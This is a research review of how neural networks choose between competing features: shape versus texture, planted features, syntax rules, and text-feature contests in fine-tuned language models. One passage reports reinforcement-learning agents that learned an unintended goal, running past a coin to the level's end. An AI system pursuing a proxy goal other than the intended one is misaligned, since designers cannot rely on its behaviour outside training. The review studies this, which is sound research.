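Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three criticisms of the test. One is that the texture images also contain shape and color. For manufactured objects, the texture image shows many copies of the object, such as an image filled with bottles for "bottle". A network that recognizes one of these small bottles by its shape is then scored as following texture.

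Another complaint is that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape takes up only part of it. Networks that add up evidence from across an image then receive more evidence for the texture. In a control experiment that supports this, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of a different object and left the background white, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker. They considered these images harder to interpret, however, because an outline filled with texture does not separate the two features clearly.

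The last complaint is that the people responded by clicking on icons that showed the silhouettes of objects, which may have steered them toward shape when they were unsure. Burgert and colleagues used written category names instead, but their study contained no conflict images, so nobody knows how much the icons contributed to the 95.9%.

People may also have chosen shape because they could not recognize the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in individual images. They scored 0.73 for the shapes in the conflict images and 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

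Kim and colleagues also object that shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise when a network gets worse at recognizing texture but no better at recognizing shape. This happened in one of the comparisons by Hermann and colleagues. A ResNet-50 trained to detect how far a picture was rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on category labels. But it named the shape in 14.2% of the images, hardly more than the other network's 13.5%. Nearly all of the difference came from texture decisions, which fell from 48.2% to 29.8%. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect when they stored networks' weights with less and less precision. Measured shape bias rose even as the networks got worse at recognizing both features.

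The set of allowed answers also has a large effect on measured shape bias. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 categories, but the conflict test allows only a few of them as answers. Kim and colleagues averaged the results of many convolutional networks on the conflict images. With all categories allowed, the top answer matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. With the restricted set, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages imply a shape bias of 16% with all categories and 40% with the restricted set, for the same networks and images.

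### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose suppression tests instead. They took 800 ordinary photographs from the same 16 categories and weakened one feature at a time. To suppress shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up an object's overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the shape of its parts, which they call local shape. To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. To suppress color, they converted the photographs to shades of gray. Twenty people and a dozen networks then classified the altered photographs. The table shows how much of their original accuracy they kept.

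| | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Color suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters without local shape. Newer training methods greatly reduced the loss in the same architecture. ConvNeXtV2 did slightly better, but it combines newer training with a newer convolutional design, so either could be responsible. EfficientNet remained as dependent on local shape as the standard ResNet-50.

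The columns for texture and local shape are hard to compare directly. By the researchers' measures, a filter like the one in the study leaves about 52% of an image's texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves about 18% of its shape. The networks might have lost more accuracy if the filter had removed texture as thoroughly as the shuffle removed shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. Some newer training methods cover parts of the training images, which may have prepared networks for this kind of damage.

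The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy on pictures cut into nine pieces and shuffled, so it depended more on local patterns than on the overall outline, as Geirhos and colleagues also concluded. Part of the dispute is over what to call these patterns, since a small piece of a bottle can be part of a "bottle texture" in one study and count as local shape in the other.

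Reliance also varies with the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on five datasets of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of aerial or satellite images. On photographs, suppressing shape hurt performance the most. The medical networks depended more on color, except on chest X-rays, which have none. The satellite networks depended most on texture, probably because categories such as fields and residential areas are mostly repeated patterns. The intended feature can therefore differ between tasks, and a method that pushes a network toward shape could make it worse at classifying satellite images.

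### Preference and reliance

Preferring a feature under conflict is different from relying on it in ordinary use. People followed shape in 96% of decisions on conflict images, yet they kept 97% of their accuracy on photographs cut into nine pieces and shuffled. The details within the pieces are usually enough for them to recognize an object.

A network can have a shape bias of 0% and still lose no accuracy when texture is removed. Suppose it gives an animal's category 3 points for the right texture and 2 points for the right outline, and no other category gets more than 1 point. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2. The network chooses the texture's category in every such conflict, so its shape bias is 0%. When the texture is removed from an ordinary photograph of an elephant, "elephant" still gets 2 points and wins.

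If the photograph is harder and another category gets 2.5 points, the same removal causes an error. Reliance therefore depends on the images and the competing categories as well as the network. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, so losses on more typical photographs could be larger.

Which quantity is more useful depends on what will change after training. If new inputs will combine familiar features in new ways, a conflict test is a better guide to the mistakes a classifier will make. If a feature may be missing or degraded, as when a camera is out of focus, a suppression test is more informative.

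Kim and colleagues built a benchmark that shows shape and texture in separate images. It has 6,000 images from 20 categories, ten that people recognize mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberries. For each image, a network ranks all the ImageNet categories and scores 1 divided by the rank of the correct one, so second place scores 1/2. Texture accounted for 49% of ResNet-50's combined score, whereas the conflict test gave 77%. But the two halves of the benchmark show different objects, so a nearly even split may only mean that the researchers made them about equally difficult. The benchmark also cannot show what a network does when shape and texture disagree.

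### The arrangement of parts

"Shape" can refer to an object's contours or to the way its parts fit together. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested the second in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to produce sets of 16 square pieces that form different pictures in two arrangements, for example a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so only the arrangement distinguishes them. A network succeeds on a pair if it names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on one pair in 81.

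Scores varied widely across the 86 models, even among those with similar ImageNet accuracy. A vision transformer trained on category labels succeeded on 24% of pairs, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match images with text, succeeded on 78%, though their ImageNet accuracies were 76% and 75%. ResNet-50 scored 17%, and the best models came close to human performance. Networks restricted to small windows scored between 1% and 6%, so the edges between pieces are not enough to solve the task.

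Training on stylized images raised shape bias substantially but had little effect on this score, so a network can evidently learn to ignore texture without learning how the parts of an object fit together. Adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to cause errors, had the same result. Kim and colleagues also found that it increased shape bias on the conflict images but did not significantly change shape preference on their own benchmark. A high shape bias is therefore weak evidence that a network recognizes objects as people do.

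Doshi and colleagues also examined how the successful models work, using DINOv2, a transformer that learns from images without labels or text. They limited attention in selected layers so that each image patch could draw only on its nearest neighbors. The score dropped sharply when they did this in the middle layers, but hardly changed when they blocked the nearest neighbors and allowed only distant patches. Recognizing the arrangement thus seems to require long-range comparisons.

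### A training diet modeled on human development

Infants see blurred images with weak colors and can detect only strong contrasts. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of how human vision develops from birth to age 25 and altered training images to match. The images started out blurred, lacking color and faint detail, and gradually became normal during training. All tests used sharp images.

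An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. Strong early restrictions raised shape bias to 90%, within the human range. Milder restrictions raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A higher shape bias therefore need not come with the loss of accuracy that Hermann and colleagues saw.

Contrast had the greatest influence. Restricting contrast alone produced a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for sharpness alone and 85% for all three restrictions together. Strong contrasts tend to mark the outlines of objects and faint ones tend to belong to textures, so the network's early training images had clear outlines and little texture. Applying the same restrictions in random order produced a weaker preference for shape. Gradient starvation could explain this if the network learned shape first, but the experiment did not test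 that.

The networks also got better at recognizing abstract shapes formed by the layout of natural scenes. The version with the strongest restrictions, this time trained on ImageNet, named the hidden shape in 36% of cases, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14% for one trained on stylized images. The developmental diet thus seems to have taught the network more about how parts are arranged than stylized training did.

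### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words. Many connect an image encoder, often from CLIP, to a language model. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the conflict images to a range of these models and asked which of the 16 categories best described each image. The models' shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, far above ResNet-50's 22% but well below people's. Average shape bias was similar when the models wrote short captions instead.

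Much of this preference probably comes from the encoder. CLIP's encoder alone had a shape bias of about 60%. Gavrikov and colleagues compared eleven full models with the encoders inside them, and shape bias was higher in the full model in five cases and lower in six. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. Training an encoder on images and text together may matter more than adding a language model afterwards. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) supports this, finding that image classifiers moved from texture toward shape on conflict images when language guided their training. However, a model can recognize the arrangement of parts without training on text, since DINOv2 did so on 61% of the visual anagrams.

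The language model still affects individual answers. In three models whose probabilities Gavrikov and colleagues could inspect, nearly all the probability went to a single answer. In one, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most likely answers included both the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. The encoder had extracted information about both, but the language model seems to have used only one.

A prompt can shift the preference to some extent. Asking the models to identify the texture usually had a clear effect, while asking for the shape often gave about the same result as a neutral question. The researchers then had a language model write prompts, measure their effect and revise them. With these prompts, the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49% to 72%, with little change in accuracy. The search used the test images, so the prompts may work less well on other images, though a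 better search might find stronger ones. People can't fully override their preference either. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape and choose the texture, the participants' shape bias fell only to about 70%.

These prompting experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and the range may differ in current ones. Lu and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on the hidden shapes. Even with explicit instructions to look for the shape, GPT-4o found it in 15% of the pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21% and Llama 4 Scout in 12%. A prompt can only use features the image encoder has extracted, which may be why the instructions did not help more.

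## Planted features in networks trained from scratch

In planted-feature studies, researchers build the training data themselves, so they know how often the features indicate the same label and can keep the combinations they need for a conflict test out of training. Nobody knows exactly how often shape and texture indicate the same label in ImageNet, which makes it hard to tell how much of a network's preference comes from the photographs. Most of the networks in planted-feature studies start from random weights, so earlier training can't affect the result.

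### Two features that always match

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colors, with 100 versions of each combination. From these 100,000 images they chose training sets in which two features always matched. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could name the class from either color or shape. After training AlexNet and ResNet-50, they measured how well probes could recover each feature from the networks' activations.

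When color and shape were redundant, the probes recovered color almost perfectly and shape much less well. In two of AlexNet's layers, shape was even harder to recover than before training. When shape and texture were redundant, the probes recovered shape better than texture. In untrained networks, too, color was easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture. Probing an untrained network takes little compute and can therefore be a practical way to help predict which feature training will favor. Unlike most ImageNet networks, these networks favored shape over texture. This may be because Hermann and Lampinen did not crop their images, since random cropping makes ImageNet networks rely more on texture.

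A network can hold information without using it, so Hermann and Lampinen also tested directly which features their networks used. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. One half held an easy feature, which a single layer can extract, and the other half held a hard feature, which requires combining digits nonlinearly. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of training examples, and the researchers varied how often the easy feature matched it. They then measured how much the networks relied on each feature, using inputs where the other feature no longer predicted the label.

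The network already relied more on the easy feature when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time. Probes could recover the easy feature even when it was useless, but could reliably recover the hard one only when the network was using it. By the description-length calculation, the hard feature would save about 65 bits on the labels of the training set, which had only 256 examples. That may be fewer bits than are needed to describe the feature.

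### Digits joined to photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made the features much more unequal. They placed a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset above a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Every image in one class combined a 0 with a car, and every image in the other combined a 1 with a truck. For the test, they shuffled either the digits or the photographs among the images, so the shuffled half no longer predicted the label.

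Four kinds of convolutional network did no better than guessing when the digits were shuffled, but shuffling the photographs did not change the networks' answers and hardly changed their confidence. The networks could have learned the photographs, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on those alone. The digits were slightly more useful, however, because they allowed 100% accuracy.

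Artificial data removed this complication. Each input was a list of numbers, and any one of them was enough to determine the label. A single threshold separated the classes along a simple feature, while along a complex feature the classes alternated across five or seven ranges. Networks relied entirely on the simple feature, even when the input contained 249 complex ones.

Next, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature noisy, so that it gave the right label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature remained perfect. The networks still used only the simple feature and got about 95% of test cases right. Most of them got more than 99% of the training examples right, which is more than the simple feature alone allows, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions instead of learning a complex feature that would have explained them. The same networks reached 100% on test cases when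 the researchers removed the simple feature from the data. Combining several independently trained networks did not help, because they all relied on the same simple feature.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports a similar result with ten classes, pairing each digit with one CIFAR-10 category. When the test images combined digits and photographs at random, the network again relied mainly on the digits.

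A network can learn to use the photographs if researchers block what it would otherwise learn first. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* does this in rounds. It trains a small four-layer network, finds the three strongest input directions in each weight matrix, and then trains a new network that cannot use those directions. Each round blocks three more. The test replaces either the digit or the photograph with one from the opposite class and keeps the original label.

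In the first round, replacing the digit caused errors in nearly 100% of cases, and replacing the photograph had no effect. In later rounds, replacing the photograph caused errors in more than 60% of cases. Errors on ordinary test images also increased, since photographs are harder to classify than digits. The method is easy to apply because it doesn't require knowing which feature is intended, but it would also push a network away from an intended feature that was easy to learn.

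The method did not work on larger networks. The thesis trained groups of ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and tested how useful their features were for classifying CIFAR-100 photographs. Accuracy was 30.4% with blocking and 29.8% for groups that differed only in their random starting weights. The method may have failed because a large network can get around the restriction by learning the same features in a different arrangement of its weights.

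### Predictivity against availability

The easy features so far differed from the hard ones in kind, which makes it difficult to say how much ease is worth in terms of accuracy. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied predictivity and availability separately. Each of their inputs contains two hidden numbers, z_s for a shortcut and z_c for a core feature. Both tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other, and the distance between the classes sets the predictivity. The input is

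x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and α_s and α_c are the sizes of the features. A larger feature is more available, but its size has no effect on how well it predicts the label.

The core feature matched the label 90% of the time. Since neither feature was perfect, even an ideal classifier would make some use of both. The researchers therefore measured

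shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal classifier,

where reliance runs from −1 for a classifier that uses only the core feature to +1 for one that uses only the shortcut.

When both features were right 90% of the time, networks favored the larger one. If it was large enough, they favored it even when it was less predictive, for example when it was right 85% of the time but 64 times as large. The bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little bias, as expected when the features often disagree in the training data.

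The researchers also derived a rule for this trade-off in very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Such a network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

a₁·μ₁ > a₂·μ₂,

where a is the size of a feature and μ is half the distance between its class averages. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85% to μ = 1.04. The less predictive feature should therefore have more influence once it is about 24% larger. The derivation relies on several approximations, so this threshold is at best a rough guide for real networks.

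In images, the counterpart of size is the area an object covers. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors both indicated the label. The network was biased toward the larger object, even when that object's color was less predictive. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The type of bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, the network's mistakes on birds with the opposite background increased much more than an ideal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, removing parts of the background or removing the background's color reduced these mistakes.

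Availability is harder to separate from predictivity when researchers have to measure it instead of setting it. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose when the shortcut matched the correct label more often. A high availability score may therefore partly reflect predictivity, and if so, it would be a poor explanation for why a network favored a less predictive feature.

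### Parity features in simple networks and transformers

*Sometimes less is more* uses parity to control how hard each feature is to learn. Each feature is a string of d bits whose value depends on whether an unknown half of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Longer strings are harder to learn, and flipping some of the answers makes a feature less predictive. Alasdair Paren, who ran the study, compared a simple three-layer network with a small three-block transformer.

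Both networks learned a perfectly predictive 16-bit feature from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. Memorizing the examples would have fitted the training data equally well, so simplicity bias helped in this case. The transformer handled wrong labels better than the simple network but had more trouble with long strings. The simple network often memorized the wrong labels, though it learned longer strings as the amount of data grew.

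One dataset contained five short features that were each right 60% of the time and one longer feature that was always right. If the short features err independently, a majority vote among them is right only 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted almost all of the training data, but neither learned the reliable feature when it had ten or more bits and the short features had four or six. In the experiment with the noisy simple feature, the networks also fitted the training set without learning the rule that explained it.

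An unlimited supply of new examples improved the simple network's results but often made the transformer's worse, seemingly because the transformer needed more training steps. With a single 18-bit feature and 10,000 steps, the transformer got 75.7% of test cases right after training on 8,000 different examples, but only 50.1% after training on 80,000. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, accuracy with 80,000 examples was 100%. More data may therefore fail to change which feature a network uses because training stops too early. The comparison between the two architectures is less certain, since the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings.

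### Word order and sentence structure

Linguists have studied one confound in English grammar for decades. English speakers turn "my walrus does giggle" into a question by moving the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. A learner could infer a word-order rule, that the first auxiliary always moves. The correct rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, so it depends on how phrases are nested, which linguists draw as a tree. The two rules give different questions for "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The word-order rule produces "don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" and the tree rule produces "do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules but learn the tree rule anyway, so they must have an innate bias toward it.

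In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks on questions that fit both rules and tested them on sentences like the one about zebras. Their second task was changing verbs from past to present tense. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the tree rule gives "swims", which agrees with the zebra, and the word-order rule gives "swim", which agrees with the nearest noun. Most of the networks were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state. The table shows how often some of them followed the tree rule on the test sentences, as medians over 100 training runs.

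| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 2% | 4% |
| GRU (another recurrent network) | 1% | 4% |
| GRU with attention based on position | 78% | 0% |
| GRU given brackets that mark the structure | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-shaped network, correct trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-shaped network, wrong trees | 5% | 7% |

Small changes to the architecture could reverse the outcome on questions, and so could the random seed. In one type of network, the share of tree-rule answers ranged from 17% to 90% between runs that differed only in their seeds. No ordinary recurrent network followed the tree rule on both tasks, so the GRU with attention probably had some bias that happened to suit questions, rather than a general preference for trees. Only a network built around the correct tree of each sentence followed the tree rule on both.

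When McCoy and colleagues added training questions that fit only one of the two rules, both the tree-shaped network and a plain GRU learned that rule, whichever it was, and always chose the right first word. The architecture determined which rule the networks learned only when the training data fit both.

### How much evidence settles the choice

Training data can give direct evidence for one of two rules, through examples on which the rules give different answers, but it can also give indirect evidence. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers on questions that all fitted both rules and on statements that the model only had to repeat. Some statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the sentence about zebras. Repeating such a statement does not show the model how to form a question from it, but to predict each next word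 the model has to keep track of which verb belongs to which subject, and a tree makes this easier.

When no training statement had a clause in the middle, none of the 50 runs led to the tree rule. When every statement had one, most runs did. The recurrent networks of McCoy and colleagues had also seen such statements but mostly followed word order, so the effect of indirect evidence depends on the learner.

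Mixed evidence made the outcome less predictable. When about 10% of the examples were statements that favor word order, some runs settled on the tree rule and others on the word-order rule. Others kept switching between the two during training, even though their accuracy on ordinary test sentences was perfect throughout. In the tense task, Qin and colleagues varied the share of sentences with a clause in the middle but kept every sentence consistent with both rules. When 5% of the sentences had such a clause, most runs failed to learn the tree rule, but as the share rose toward 50%, most runs learned it.

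Direct evidence works in much smaller amounts. *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* (2023) reports on models that had to learn from images and text which noun a verb agrees with. The models followed word order at first, but gradually moved to the tree rule when more than about 0.5% of the training sentences (50 in 10,000) distinguished the rules.

The evidence can also come from an earlier stage of training. In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) fine-tuned versions of T5, a language model pretrained on web text, on 100,000 examples that fitted both rules. Many of these models followed the tree rule on the test sentences, though earlier studies had found that similar models without pretraining did not. Adding layers strengthened this preference more than making the layers wider did. Models trained on speech addressed to children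 acquired the preference from about a tenth as much text as models trained on web pages or Wikipedia.

Ordinary English text contains many sentences that distinguish the two rules, so T5 may have learned which rule English follows before fine-tuning. A stricter test is whether evidence from one language affects the choice of rule in another. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, trained a small GPT-2 model first on one language and then on English. They removed the English sentences that could show whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. In one condition, half of the first-language text consisted of sentences that support the tree rule, and in the other, that text also lacked such sentences.

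With German as the first language, the evidence raised accuracy on English test sentences from 52.8% to 54.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The gain was 1.0 percentage point for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. Even when the first language was also English, the gain was only 5.5 points. It shrank to 0.8 points when Yamaguchi and colleagues gave every English word a new code in the second stage, so that the two stages shared no vocabulary. When the stages shared 1,000 tokens, the gain was 5.8 points. The models seem to have learned a rule that was partly tied to particular words. But the researchers kept most of the weights fixed during the second stage, and a model that can change all of its weights might transfer more or less.

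### Agents that learn the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, confounded features can lead an agent to learn a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the training levels, so getting the coin and running to the end of the level earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

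The researchers then varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. A share of 2% was enough to make agents miss the coin much less often. These levels are direct evidence that the reward depends on the coin, since an agent that runs past it earns nothing. The same researchers also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went to the gem. Color had more influence than shape, as in Hermann and Lampinen's networks.

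An agent's own actions can also break a correlation that held in its training data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. Suppose the video shows a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If a stop lasts 30 frames, the light is on in the last 29 of them, because it reflects what the driver did one frame earlier. "Brake when the light is on" therefore fits the recordings almost perfectly. But the light is an effect of braking, and the cause may be a pedestrian in the road. A model that has learned this rule won't start braking when it drives by itself, because the light comes on only after it brakes.

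The researchers reproduced the problem in Atari games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen. Models trained with this display predicted the recorded actions better but played worse. Testing on held-out recordings cannot reveal this error, because a human was in control in all of them. To find the right features, the researchers trained a network that could act on many different subsets of its inputs. They then chose between the subsets by letting the network play, or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the subsets led to different actions.

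### What may change with pretrained models

These experiments are good evidence that availability can outweigh predictivity, and that a network can ignore a feature it is able to learn. The numbers are less likely to apply to a pretrained model, since pretraining changes which features are easy to use. The results with T5 show that pretraining can change which rule a model follows after training on ambiguous sentences. But some biases survive pretraining. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet still relied too much on the background in the Waterbirds pictures.

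The planted features were also few and easy to tell apart, so the researchers could list the likely rules in advance. A pretrained language model has many more features, including some that describe the writer of a text or the situation it was written in. Its training data could fit one of these features even though nobody planted it or thought to test for it.

Qin and colleagues also trained their transformers for much longer than fine-tuning usually lasts. They trained for 300,000 steps, and some runs were still switching between rules during that time. The feature that a pretrained model uses after fine-tuning may therefore depend more on what it can learn quickly than on what it would eventually settle on.

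## Contests between text features in fine-tuned language models

Pretrained language models represent features of a text such as its language, tone, subject, grammar and truthfulness. To find out which of two features a model will use after fine-tuning, researchers fine-tune it on texts where both features predict the same answer, then give it a conflict test on texts where they predict different answers.

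Text features also correlate in ordinary training data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models learn to associate certain sentence patterns with certain subject areas, and that this association can override a prompt's meaning.

### Surface features against grammar

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They built 20 classification tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. One grammatical feature was whether the main verb ends in "-ing", as it does in "cats who eat mice are purring" but not in "cats who are eating mice purr". The surface features included sentence length, whether the sentence contained the word "the", and whether it was in title case. The test sentences followed different templates from the training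 sentences, so a model couldn't succeed by memorizing a template.

The researchers pretrained twelve RoBERTa models on between one million and one billion words and compared them with the public version, which had seen about 30 billion. Most models could learn any of the features when it was the only one that predicted the label. When a grammatical and a surface feature both fit, however, the twelve models mostly followed the surface feature. Only the public version followed the grammatical feature with some regularity, and it still often followed the surface one. A model therefore needs far more pretraining text to prefer grammatical features than to represent them.

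Models pretrained on more text also needed fewer counterexamples to favor grammar over the surface feature. Models pretrained on a billion words began to favor grammar when somewhere between 10 and 30 of the 10,000 sentences in their fine-tuning set contradicted the surface feature. Models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 30 and 100 such sentences, and models pretrained on one million words never fully switched to grammar.

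The results also depended on the surface feature. Most models did not rely on sentence length even without counterexamples, but they relied on title case far more than on grammar. The public RoBERTa usually did not rely on the word "the", although the word's presence predicted every training label.

### Predicting the winner from extractability

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, looked for a way to predict which feature a model would use. They started from a known failure of BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT labeled "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. In the training data, 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap had the label "implies". Yet classifiers can recover who did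 what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, so the activations contained the information needed to avoid the mistake.

Lovering and colleagues proposed that a model's choice depends on how easily it can extract the intended feature compared with the unintended one. They measured this by description length, which is short for features that a classifier learns from few examples, much as Marty and colleagues later did for image features. The measure of interest is the ratio

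relative extractability = description length of unintended feature / description length of intended feature,

which is above 1 when the intended feature is easier to extract.

They then fine-tuned several models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 datasets that each paired a grammatical rule with an unintended feature such as sentence length or tense. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples that gave almost perfect test results. Models needed fewer counterexamples when relative extractability was higher, with correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract, models often learned it without any counterexamples.

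All the counterexamples in the tests, however, had the unintended feature without the intended one. In the two-by-two table, such examples fit both a rule that uses the intended feature alone and a rule that requires both features. Distinguishing these rules requires sentences with only the intended feature, which are hard to write for grammatical rules, so the test sets had none. In a separate experiment with number sequences, where such cases were easy to produce, a small recurrent network kept making mistakes on them when the intended feature was hard to extract. Lovering and colleagues also point out that they did not establish causation, which would require changing how extractable a feature is before fine-tuning and seeing whether the outcome changes.

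The same relationship appears in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue movie reviews. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of 10, and a reward model scored positive text higher if the rating was above 6 and negative text higher otherwise. The word "review" appeared before every high rating, so GPT-2 could get the same reward by responding to that word instead of the number.

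Without counterexamples, GPT-2 earned more reward on conflict prompts in tasks where the intended feature was easier to extract. In three harder tasks, it stopped relying on the unintended feature only when counterexamples made up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts. Results on prompts with only the intended feature were mixed, which suggests that GPT-2 had sometimes learned to require both features. In the hardest task, training with a large share of counterexamples also lowered the reward on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to always write negative text.

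### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 prompts with 16 labeled examples that fitted two rules. For example, every text labeled 1 was a positive movie review and every text labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review. They then asked the model to label texts such as positive restaurant reviews.

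Both versions of GPT-3 in the study generally followed sentiment over topic, length or final punctuation. They differed when judging whether one sentence implies another, in a test where one label's examples came from government documents and the other's from fiction. When genre and implication conflicted, the original model followed genre in 88% of cases, and a version trained to follow instructions did so in 29%. This suggests that instruction training can change which feature a model prefers, although the two versions also differed in their pretraining data.

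Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models toward the less obvious feature. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words such as "short" and "long", added an instruction, added an explanation to each example, or replaced half of the examples with ones that fitted only the chosen feature. The table gives the share of conflict cases in which the instruction-trained model followed the chosen feature instead of implication.

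| Chosen feature | No steering | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | New examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre (government or fiction) | 29% | 96% | 71% | 76% | 66% |
| Contains a negation | 35% | 34% | 63% | 44% | 35% |
| Length | 27% | 23% | 34% | 54% | 40% |
| Shared words | 39% | 36% | 35% | 42% | 52% |

Steering worked well for genre, which concerns what the texts are about, but much less well for length and shared words. Label words also moved the model toward genre more than a set of eight counterexamples did. Label words would not have helped a learner that only fitted the examples, once those examples ruled out the other feature. Si and colleagues suggest that a prompt may work partly by helping the model identify a task it has already learned.

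### A tournament of 37 features

Each of these studies covers only a few features, and their results are hard to compare. A study published in August 2026 compared 37 text features directly. They included language, formality, emotional tone, lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). Some were simple marks, such as a planted word or a fixed opening sentence.

In one contest between language and code, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, to sort passages into two categories, X and Y.

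| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | X in training | test only |
| English | test only | Y in training |

The model could fit the training data by learning to recognize either Spanish or code. It classified the test passages by whether they were in Spanish, so it grouped Spanish prose with Spanish code.

The researchers could build 663 of the 666 possible pairs. They ran each pair in both directions, for a total of 1,326 contests. For example, they also trained on English code against Spanish prose. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each one had the right features. Both categories used the same pool of topics, so a passage's topic did not predict its label.

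To measure how clearly one feature won, the researchers used log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. The margin of feature A over feature B is

margin(A, B) = ½ × (log-odds of A's answer in one test group + log-odds of A's answer in the other).

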